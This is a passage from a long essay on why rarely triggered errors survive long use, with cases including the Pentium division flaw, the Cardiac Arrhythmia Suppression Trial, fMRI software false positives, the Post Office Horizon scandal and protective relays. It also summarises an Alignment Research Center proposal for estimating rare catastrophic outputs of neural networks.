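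Adams's data cover only errors that somebody found, so the rarest errors are probably under-represented. They also count failures without accounting for how much harm each one does. Cobb and Mills use the data to argue that testers should imitate ordinary use, which by their calculation raises the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to exercise every path through the program. That is good advice if all failures do about the same harm. But if the harm rises as the trigger rate falls, as in the borderline case above, every error carries the same expected harm, and repairing a frequent error prevents no more harm than repairing a rare one.

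### Missed failures and bad repairs

So far we have assumed that people recognise every failure. If each failure leads somebody to the error with probability *q*, as before, the error survives with probability exp(−*qrt*), and the bound becomes *N*/(*qet*). If people recognise one failure in ten, they need ten times as much use to reach the same bound. Bishop and Bloomfield get the same result by assuming that a fixed number of failures must occur before each repair. If *q* is zero, as it may be for silent failures, the error remains and use does not reduce the risk.

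Repairs can introduce errors as well as remove them, so when an error is triggered rarely enough, repairing it can be riskier than leaving it alone. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced came from an earlier attempt to repair something else. Adams advised that once a product had been in use for some hundreds of months, a typical user would probably do better to wait for most remaining errors to cause trouble than to install every repair in advance.

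Bishop and Bloomfield reply that a bad repair should matter little in the long run. For the new error, time in use is counted from the day of the repair, and after enough further use the bound on its contribution to the failure rate is close to the bound for the error it replaced. This is reassuring if people eventually stop changing the program, but many programs keep changing. If programmers keep adding *a* new errors a year, and users remove each one at its first failure, the number of errors grows until they are removed as fast as they are added. The program then fails *a* times a year, however rarely each error is triggered. More use cannot lower that rate, because each new error will eventually cause one failure. But if each error is triggered only once in a thousand years, the program could take millennia to reach that rate, and it would fail much less often in the meantime while its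 errors accumulated.

The model also assumes that removing one error leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails for OPERA's two timing errors, which partly cancelled each other out, and for the compiler error behind Anthropic's workaround.

### What ten good years predict

People who rely on a program know how long it has worked, but they seldom know how many errors it has or how rare the triggers are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far anyone can predict a program's future reliability from such a record.

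They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about the program's failure rate) and revises it in the light of the record. For an observer who knows nothing about the program beforehand, the result is very simple. After a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without a failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

The same formula follows from treating every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. A failure-free period makes high rates less plausible, and averaging over the rates, weighted by their updated plausibility, gives the formula. The town with ten failure-free years behind it has a 10 in 11 chance of getting through the next year without a failure and an even chance of getting through the next ten, provided that conditions stay the same. It would need about 990 failure-free years to be 99 per cent sure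 of the next ten.

The prediction also depends on what the observer believed before the test. Engineers who know that a careful team wrote the program, for example, should expect it to be better than average. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula allows for such beliefs. In the simplest version, good prior beliefs work like extra hours of failure-free use before the test. An observer who credits the program with a million such hours and then runs it for a thousand without failure will predict a median of 1,001,000 further hours before the first failure, and all but a thousand of those hours come from the prior beliefs.

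A good record with earlier products doesn't justify such confidence either. If a method of writing software has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 12.

When a system's failure can kill people, it is very hard to show through use alone that the system is safe enough. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

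Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testing one copy of the software until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

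Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could repair errors as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, testers had removed errors one at a time from a small program, and six repairs reduced its chance of failing on a given input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last error would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

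Such calculations show how little anyone can learn by waiting for failures, but they don't mean the software is bad. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable. They cite the Bell telephone exchanges in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Testers can also get around the limit for some systems. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can try ten inputs a second, a test that would otherwise take a million years could take little more than one. This should especially help with protective functions. The waterworks could simulate thousands of power cuts instead of waiting for real ones. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had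 made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt was now about other things, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that judges the results is correct. If the simulation used the same wrong address for the pump as the program, the program would pass every time.

One can also argue that a program has no errors at all. *N* in the bound can be an expected number of errors, which may be well below one for a very simple program. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends Bishop and Bloomfield's theory to this case and finds that the chance of running without failure for any further period, however long, can then be high. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the emergency routine is flawless, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail because of its own errors. The evidence that it is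 flawless would have to come mainly from proof or inspection, because a routine that has never had to run will have a record free of failures whether or not it contains errors.

### The Pentium's faulty divisions

An error's trigger rate depends on how the product is used as well as on the error itself. Intel's Pentium processor was a large-scale example in 1994. Some entries were missing from a table that the chip used for division, so it gave slightly wrong answers for certain pairs of numbers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed inconsistent results after he added a Pentium machine to the computers running his long calculation with prime numbers.

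Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days and stopped shipping those computers in December. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, although both companies were describing the same missing entries.

Most of the gap comes from Intel's and IBM's assumptions about use. Intel assumed about 1,000 divisions a day and numbers drawn at random, for which about one division in nine billion goes wrong. IBM assumed over four million divisions a day and thought that the numbers people put into spreadsheets would hit the flaw about 90 times as often as random ones. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, since Intel wanted to avoid replacing the chips and IBM was helping to sell a rival processor. Still, neither figure is absurd, because someone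 who recalculates a large financial model all day would trigger the flaw far more often than someone who adds up a household budget.

The difference matters for anyone who relies on other people's experience. A million users who each do a few divisions a day might report no trouble for years, but their record would be poor evidence for a bank that does millions a day. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in general, and added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one user's environment to predict reliability in another. There has since been some progress on parts of the problem. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what one can claim from tests when real operation has a different mix of demands.

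The same user can also start using a program differently. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that when a program with several separate modes of use enters a new one, its usage time in that mode is effectively zero. Suppose that the waterworks program has run for ten years in normal conditions and for two hours in an emergency, and that its normal routines started with 100 errors and its emergency routines with five. The bound for normal operation is one failure in about 100 days. Only the two hours count toward the bound for emergency operation, which is nearly one failure an hour and hardly a useful guarantee.

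Bishop and Bloomfield expect a program's failure rate to jump whenever the program enters a new mode of operation, and to settle once it has run in every mode often enough. This is reasonable when the modes alternate every week, but less helpful when the new mode occurs only during a once-in-a-century flood.

### A million copies

Many of the impossibly long waiting times above shrink if enough people use the same product. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) models the expected number of failures in unchanging software as proportional to its total running time across all machines. A million copies running for a day accumulate more than 2,700 years of use. This is how IBM could learn about errors that a single customer would meet once in 5,000 years.

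The addition doesn't work when copies share a trigger. Two errors might each affect any given copy once in a thousand years on average, but one occurs when a user happens to type an unusual input, and the other occurs when there is a worldwide crisis.

With a million copies, either error can be expected to cause about 1,000 failures a year until somebody finds it. The unusual input causes two or three failures a day, so somebody will probably recognise the error within the first few days, and the chance that it is still there after a year is practically zero. The crisis has a 99.9 per cent chance of not happening in the first year. A year without trouble therefore hardly changes the expected harm from the crisis, which comes from a small chance of a million failures on the same day.

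In the model, running a million copies multiplies the use *t* for independent triggers but not for shared ones. After a year, an error with an independent trigger contributes at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37, failures a year across all copies combined, regardless of how many there are. With a shared trigger, the same limit applies to the number of crises, and every copy fails in each crisis. More copies therefore make an independent error safer to live with over time and a shared one more dangerous, at least when the harm grows with the number of failures.

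Real triggers often don't reach all users at once. A heat wave affects one country and not another, and a date arrives in New Zealand before Britain, so some users may get a warning. But the number of copies is a poor measure of how much has been learned unless we also know how varied their conditions were.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting

If a failure is too rare to observe, it might still be possible to calculate its probability from the system's inner workings. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes doing this for AI systems built on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that pass their input through many layers of calculation. Researchers can inspect every intermediate value.

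The usual method is to search for an input that makes the system do something terrible, then train the system not to do it again. This works only if the search finds such an input, and if one input in a trillion leads to disaster, a billion trials will most likely find none. The Center would rather specify a range of possible inputs and estimate the chance of disaster across all of them, which doesn't require finding an example.

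In the proposal's example, a separate program classes an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in twenty respects at once. Researchers might find a feature inside the network that produces each kind of extremity, and observe that each feature is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance that all twenty are active at once is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Nobody could measure a chance that small by trial, but each feature is active often enough to observe quickly.

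A more general version works through the network layer by layer. Researchers model the inputs as a bell curve in many dimensions, defined by the average of each value and how the values vary together. They calculate the same quantities for the first layer's outputs, treat those outputs as a new bell curve, and repeat this for each later layer. They use the final bell curve to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output.

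The bell curve is only an approximation after the first layer, and an approximation that is slightly off in the middle of the curve can be very far off at the edges. The Center's other main method, which breaks each layer into independent features, has a related weakness because it selects features by how well they describe typical behaviour. It might leave out a feature that indicates lethal actions, which could be essential for estimating the chance of disaster but almost useless for describing typical behaviour. The Center calls finding a better criterion for selecting features one of the major open questions for this approach.

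In the experiments the Center describes, its methods had not beaten the best versions of importance sampling. This older technique draws more inputs from regions where failures seem more likely, then gives those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. It can measure much rarer events than plain random sampling, but it still relies on finding some failures.

The figure of 10^−40 assumes that the twenty features are active independently of one another. If they tend to be active on the same inputs, the true chance could be anything up to one in a hundred. Software engineers hoped for similar independence when separate teams wrote versions of the same program. If each of two versions failed on one input in 10,000, both should fail together on only one in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found an improvement, but a much smaller one than independence would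 give. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody.

Even a perfect calculation would apply only to the range of inputs somebody had specified. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that inputs may change once a system is in use. Its method could find a one-in-a-trillion danger within the specified range and still miss a kind of crisis nobody had thought to include.

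## Can an error do great harm without being recognised?

An error can survive long use even if its trigger occurs every day, as long as *q*, the chance that a failure leads somebody to recognise the error, is low enough. Suppose one error causes a failure once in a thousand years, which everybody would recognise. Another causes a thousand failures a year, of which people recognise one in a million. Both errors take a thousand years to discover on average, but the second will have caused about a million failures by then.

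People usually notice when others are hurt, but they may not connect the harm with the error that caused it. A *q* of one in a million is therefore less far-fetched than it sounds for an error that does serious harm.

### Deaths that looked like the disease

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) point out in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that patients with these beats are more likely to die, and that doctors in the 1980s often gave them drugs to suppress the beats. The drugs did suppress them, but it was an error to assume that the patients would therefore live longer.

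The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this assumption in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. According to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats responded went on to the main trial. They then received a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. According to the final totals in Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

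| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Investigators tested the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they also stopped early. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

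A doctor could easily have missed the harm. Suppose she has twenty such patients on one of the first two drugs for ten months. At the trial's death rates, she has about an even chance of losing two or more of them, compared with about a 15 per cent chance if she had given them nothing. She could therefore conclude little from two deaths, and about half of the doctors in her position would not see even two. She also knows that these patients are in danger of sudden death, which is why she prescribed the drug, and their heart tracings show that it is working. Non-fatal complications gave no clue either, because they were equally common in both groups.

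A doctor who compared her patients' death rate with the rates in earlier studies of heart attack survivors would have underestimated the harm or missed it. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that 3.9 per cent of the placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with those studies.

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and the trial was a response to this. The registry entry instead cites the encouraging results of a pilot study. US regulators had approved flecainide in 1985, for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, so the harm took about four years to come to light. Nobody can count how many patients the drugs killed in that time, because their deaths looked like other patients' deaths. At the trial's rates, treating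 10,000 similar patients for ten months would cause nearly 500 extra deaths.

How easily people notice a harm depends partly on how often it happens from other causes. If flecainide had turned one patient in a thousand blue, doctors would probably have identified the cause after a few cases.

### Safety problems found after approval

Many drug problems do come to light after approval. The Hospitalist reported that the main trials before approval usually enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has only about an 18 per cent chance of including anyone who experiences it. Much about a drug therefore has to be learned while doctors are already prescribing it.

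*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had shown a new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals from the market.

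This is good evidence that consequential errors reveal themselves through use. Supervised use revealed risks in almost a third of the 222 drugs, and only three were dangerous enough to be withdrawn. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved by a faster route had later safety actions, after a median of 2.2 years, though it also counted less serious warnings.

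The figure of 4.2 years covers only the problems that somebody found, so it has the same weakness as the average time to retraction. Some problems take much longer to find. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction.

It is also hard to know how much more a regulator would find by looking harder. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and demand further studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared drugs approved before and after it took effect. The FDA took safety-related action within five years on 20.7 per cent of the earlier drugs and 14.4 per cent of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among drugs that faced action, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8,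 but across all the drugs the difference in time to first action was not statistically significant. Fewer actions could mean that the newer drugs were safer or that more of their problems remained hidden.

Supervised use also involves more than ordinary use, because somebody has to collect reports from many doctors and compare them with what would have happened without the drug. A few reports may be enough to reveal a side effect that is rare in people not taking the drug. But the extra deaths from flecainide would have been hard to recognise in such reports, because heart patients die of rhythm disturbances anyway.

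### Refusals that nobody can check

After the arrhythmia trial, flecainide's label received a boxed warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided the drug in many other heart conditions, for which the trial provided no direct evidence. If doctors are wrong about some of those patients, ordinary use is unlikely to correct them, because patients who never take the drug can't show that it would have helped.

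Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, point out that people often learn whether a decision was right only if they decided one way. Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. If the judge keeps someone in jail who would have come back, nothing happens that could reveal the mistake.

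A lender has the same problem. Suppose that it uses a program to decide on 1,000 loan applications, with these results:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (600) | 570 | 30 |
| Refused (400) | 300 | 100 |

The lender sees only the first row. It knows that 5 per cent of its borrowers default, and it may be quite satisfied with the program. But 330 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, and the lender knows of only 30. Its records would be the same whether all or none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted.

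Suppose the program contains two errors in converting foreign salaries. One makes some salaries look ten times too high and the other makes some look ten times too low, and each affects twenty applicants a year. The first error leads to loans that people can't repay, so within a year or two somebody at the lender will probably ask how these borrowers were approved. The second causes the lender to reject good customers, who go to another bank. Both errors have the same trigger rate, but *q* is high for the first and close to zero for the second.

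Experience can even make the problem worse, because each default gives the lender a reason to tighten its rules, while a wrong refusal gives it no reason to relax them. The Minneapolis Fed warns that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher, which would harm the people they refuse and society. The lender could turn away more and more people who would have repaid while its default rate fell every year, and its managers would probably take the falling rate as a sign that the program was improving.

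One can estimate the wrong refusals from approved applicants with similar records if the two groups are otherwise alike. But a loan officer or a judge may have refused somebody for a reason that was never recorded, such as how they behaved in an interview. In that case, approved people with the same recorded details are a misleading comparison.

A more reliable method is to approve a random sample of the refused applicants. If the lender did this for twenty of the 400, about fifteen would repay and about five would default, and the lender would learn that it was refusing too many people. Judges can hardly release defendants at random, but where similar cases go to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, the lenient judges' decisions provide some evidence about people whom the strict ones would have kept in jail.

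Lenient decisions can go unchecked as well as harsh ones. When a doctor decides that a patient doesn't need a test, nobody checks that decision, but the disease may reveal the mistake later, perhaps to another doctor at another hospital. No similar event reveals the mistake when a lender wrongly refuses a borrower.

### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Silent failures can escape notice even when anyone can inspect the results, as with the plausible but wrong protein structures from Chang's laboratory. In brain imaging, such failures affected the field's standard software.

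Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are more active during a task. Analysis software divides the brain into thousands of small cubes and tests each one for activity. With so many tests, some cubes will seem active by chance, so researchers often count only clusters of neighbouring active cubes that are too large to be a coincidence. The software calculates this minimum size using a model of how random noise in one cube is related to noise in the next.

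In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how often fMRI software reports brain activity that isn't there. They took scans of people who had been resting and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Since there was no task, any cluster of activity that the software linked to it was false. The software was supposed to report false clusters in 5 per cent of such analyses. With the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, the rate was as high as 60 per cent, depending on the settings.

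Running the analysis was enough to trigger this error. Researchers ran it constantly, and nothing in the result would have alerted them. A false cluster looks the same as a real one on a brain map, and a psychologist can usually think of a reason why that region should be active. Comparing the packages would not have exposed the problem either, because they relied on a similar wrong assumption about the noise.

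If researchers doubted these corrections, they seem to have thought them too strict rather than too lenient. Eklund and his colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why about 40 per cent of the papers in a sample of 241 did not report correcting for the number of tests at all.

While testing the packages, they also found a 15-year-old programming mistake in AFNI. It made the program act as if it had searched a smaller part of the brain than it had, so chance clusters seemed less likely than they were. AFNI's developers fixed it in 2015.

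How much damage the errors did is still unclear. In 2016 the three researchers published a fuller version of the work, *Cluster failure*, which at first said that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. That was roughly the entire fMRI literature, including many studies that had not used the faulty method. The researchers corrected the sentence to "a number of" studies, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the setting most prone to error. Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, replied that its method was sound if users chose a stricter setting.

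Even 3,500 is not a count of false findings, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis. Somebody would have to reanalyse the original scans to find out which results were wrong. The delay therefore left a body of papers in which readers can't easily separate the true results from the false ones. Auditors were able to expose the problem because they knew the right answer in advance, whereas ordinary users were scanning brains to learn something new.

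### Postmasters who complained

Some errors survive even though the people they harm recognise them. In September 1999 the UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters ran branches under contract. Horizon sometimes showed a loss or a gain in a branch's accounts that had not occurred.

According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that the Horizon accounting system could be wrong. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, finds that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams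 has left the evidence for this finding to later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, he says that five volumes remain and that he opposes publishing them one at a time.

The Post Office demanded that postmasters cover the apparent losses. It also prosecuted people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, using Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams thinks courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, perhaps more, were prosecuted but not convicted.

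In this case, the first two of the five steps from error to repair took place. The trigger occurred, and postmasters saw the result in their own accounts. Many also recognised it as an error, but the organisation that could have acted on their complaints blamed the postmasters.

Two things probably made this easier. Some shortfalls did come from mistakes in the branches, as Williams accepts, so there was always another explanation. The Post Office also held postmasters liable under their contracts and could recover an imaginary loss from them as if it were real, which gave it little financial reason to look for the cause.

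The prosecutions may even have seemed to confirm that Horizon was right. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, since a theft conviction would probably have meant prison. An innocent person might reasonably take that advice, but anyone who already trusted Horizon would see a guilty plea or a repayment as an admission that the money had gone.

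The replacement version that Fujitsu supplied in 2010 also showed false gains and losses, and employees of both organisations knew it. A third version followed in 2017. Williams began the inquiry assuming that it was much more robust, but he now says evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may not fully support that assumption.

Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants later sued the Post Office. In 2019, twenty years after the roll-out began, Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments. Ordinary use had revealed the errors almost at once to the people who suffered from them, and the remaining delay was the time it took to make the Post Office accept what they said.

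Thirteen people took their own lives because of false shortfalls, according to their families. Williams can't make a definite finding about the cause of all 13 deaths, but he considers the connection a real possibility. Many others went to prison, went bankrupt or lost their businesses. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received a total of about £1,731 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that 1,528 people were still waiting for a first offer more than six years after the judgment.

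### Found in the end

People did find out about the drugs, the brain scans and Horizon. The arrhythmia trial is a success for medicine, since researchers tested a popular treatment and stopped it within two years of enrolling the first patients. But errors like the lender's wrong refusals could be just as common without ever appearing on anyone's list of examples.

What exposed the errors also matters. Doctors, researchers and postmasters all used the faulty products every day, but it took a trial, an audit and a lawsuit to settle the matter. One could call these a form of use in a broad sense, because people are more likely to check things that others rely on. However, they don't work in the same way as waiting for failures. In the earlier model, the average number of failures up to discovery was 1/*q*, however many copies were in use. If *q* is practically zero and discovery depends on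 a deliberate check after *T* years, then

expected harm before discovery = *h* × *Nλ* × *T*

where *N* is again the number of copies or users, *λ* the number of failures each one has in a year, and *h* the harm from each failure. Ten times as many patients on flecainide would have meant ten times as many deaths, unless the drug's popularity had also led somebody to start the trial earlier. Popularity can also work against a check, since a treatment that everybody uses may seem to need no further testing.

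The arrhythmia trial needed only about 1,500 patients to show what doctors had not learned from ordinary practice. Such a check can be small compared with the harm, but someone has to be doubtful or curious enough about the product to arrange it, and free to do so. Eklund and his colleagues could test the brain-imaging software without anyone's permission, whereas the postmasters had to fight the Post Office in court.

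Some errors may also outlast the evidence needed to find them. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which may have produced false shortfalls of its own. The government has now announced an independent investigation into the software that came before Horizon, more than 25 years after Horizon's roll-out began. A parliamentary committee fears that many people entitled to compensation for Capture will never be identified because the records are incomplete.

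## Do hidden errors tend to strike in rare and dangerous conditions?

How much danger remains after long use depends on whether rarely triggered errors cause worse failures than frequently triggered ones. There are good reasons to expect that they do, and some evidence, but much of that evidence comes from systems that drew attention because they failed badly.

### Why rarity and harm might go together

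An error in a protective function, such as the waterworks' emergency routine, can cause a failure only when conditions are already bad, whereas an error in the nightly routine can cause one on any night, and most nights are calm.

Redundancy (keeping a spare for a part that might break) has a similar effect. Suppose the waterworks has two diesel pumps and needs only one. If the first breaks, the second takes over and the water keeps flowing. Unless somebody checks, nobody learns that the first pump has broken until the second breaks too and the town has no water.

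Overload and strange inputs, which a flood may produce together, can also trigger hidden errors. Programmers mostly test a program under the conditions they expect, so an extreme load or an odd reading can make it execute code that hardly anyone has ever run.

Repair can also create a link between rarity and severity where none existed. Imagine a program with 100 errors: 25 frequent and severe, 25 frequent and mild, 25 rare and severe, and 25 rare and mild. People soon fix all the frequent, severe errors. They fix perhaps half of the frequent, mild ones, because errors such as misspelt labels don't bother them much. Every severe error that remains has a rare trigger.

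Still, half of the rare errors in this example are mild. Many triggers are rare only because they are odd, like a customer with a one-letter surname. Engineers also presumably take more care over an emergency routine than over a label. We need data to tell which tendency is stronger.

### Error handlers in five large systems

Some of the best data come from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of five widely used programs (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis) that store or process data across many machines. They should keep working when some of the machines break.

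The five projects' public records listed 17,216 failures. Yuan and colleagues considered only failures from 2010 or later with a priority of "major" or higher, and they tried to exclude those that developers had met in their own testing. They then chose 198 at random, about 40 from each program, and two people examined each one separately. They counted a failure as catastrophic if all or most users lost normal access or lost their data. Forty-eight of the 198 met this definition.

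When something goes wrong inside such a program, for instance because another machine doesn't respond, the program signals the problem, and code called an error handler should deal with it. In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92 per cent), the program detected a problem it could have survived, but the handler dealt with it wrongly. Only 25 per cent of the other 150 failures involved a faulty handler.

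About 82 failures in the sample involved a faulty handler, and 44 of them (54 per cent) were catastrophic. Of the remaining 116 or so, only four (3 per cent) were catastrophic. A failure was about 16 times as likely to be catastrophic if it involved a faulty handler.

This is partly because these systems are designed to survive broken parts, so they seldom go down completely unless their recovery also fails. The pattern was weaker in an older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite. From 1986 to 1989, faulty recovery caused 21 per cent of all failures and 36 per cent of high-impact ones, so a failure caused by faulty recovery was about twice as likely as any other to have a high impact.

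Many of the events behind the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied were ordinary. Starting a service played a part in 58 per cent of the failures, and a user's writing data in 32 per cent. The combination of events was more unusual. Seventy-seven per cent of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88 per cent of those the events had to happen in a particular order. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often each trigger occurred.

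Simple tests or checks could have caught the errors behind 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 per cent, the handler ignored the problem or merely recorded it, shut down the whole system over something minor, or contained a note to finish it later. One unfinished handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23 per cent, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the error.

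Some programmers apparently thought their handlers would never run. One handler in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", but the error could occur if a number grew too large, and ignoring it could have lost data. In CloudStack, another program the researchers checked, somebody explained a similar gap with "Ask God not me".

### Relays that wait for a fault

Electricity grids depend on parts that seldom have to act. A protective relay monitors a power line and, when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. A defective relay may do nothing when it should act, or disconnect a healthy line when the grid is under stress. Engineers call such a defect a hidden failure, because it has no effect until something else goes wrong.

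Phadke and Thorp (1996), in *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, cite a study of significant disturbances that the North American Electric Reliability Council reported from 1984 to 1988. Relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 per cent of the major ones. Commonly, the conditions of the disturbance exposed an undetected defect in a relay. The 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States began when a relay disconnected a line because of the line's load. In New York's 1977 blackout, several relays failed to disconnect lines when they should have.

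These defects are more dangerous because of where they are triggered. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* defines a "region of vulnerability" for each type of defect, the part of the grid in which an abnormal condition can expose it. A defective relay is therefore likely to disconnect a healthy line just when there is trouble nearby and the neighbouring lines are least able to take on its load. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021) warn in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* that hidden failures can disable several nearby components at once, which greatly increases the chance of a cascade.

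This mechanism makes sense, but the figure of 75 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Relays have to act in most serious faults, so many disturbances would involve them even if every relay were sound. To tell how much worse hidden failures make a disturbance, we would also need to know how often they occur in minor disturbances. Yuan and colleagues made that comparison for error handlers, which is the main reason their result is more convincing.

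Gao, Thorp and Hou (2012), in *Case Studies*, attribute most hidden failures to maintenance problems. They propose using modern digital relays, which can monitor the protection system's condition between faults.

### How often to test a part that seldom runs

A protective part can break while nobody is using it. Suppose that the diesel pump breaks down unnoticed *b* times a year on average, and that somebody tests it every *T* years and repairs it if necessary. Just after a test, the pump works. After a further time *t*, the chance that it has broken is 1 − exp(−*bt*), which is close to *bt* when *bt* is small. This chance rises steadily from zero to about *bT* just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

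average probability of failure on demand ≈ *b* × *T* / 2

If the pump breaks about once in ten years, *b* is 0.1. With a yearly test, the average probability that it fails when the town needs it is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5 per cent. A monthly test reduces this to 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4 per cent. If nobody tests the pump for ten years, the approximation no longer holds, and the exact chance that the pump is broken by then is 63 per cent.

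With one power cut every ten years and a yearly test, the town can expect to lose its water about once in 200 years. With a monthly test, this falls to about once in 2,400 years.

The formula assumes that tests are evenly spaced and that emergencies don't cause breakdowns. A storm that floods the pump room and cuts the power violates the second assumption. The formula also applies only to parts that wear out or break, not to errors present from the start, like the wrong pump address. One good test before the emergency is enough to find such an error.

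### A Boeing 777 with a spare sensor

Official investigations show how these conditions combine. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when its displays indicated that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain switched off the autopilot, and the crew returned safely to Perth.

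The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), sets out the cause. A unit containing six accelerometers sent the flight computers data on the aircraft's motion. One accelerometer had failed in June 2001, and the unit correctly stopped using it, but it could still produce falsely high readings. Because the unit had spare accelerometers, the failure produced only a maintenance message, and airlines could decide on economic grounds when to replace the unit.

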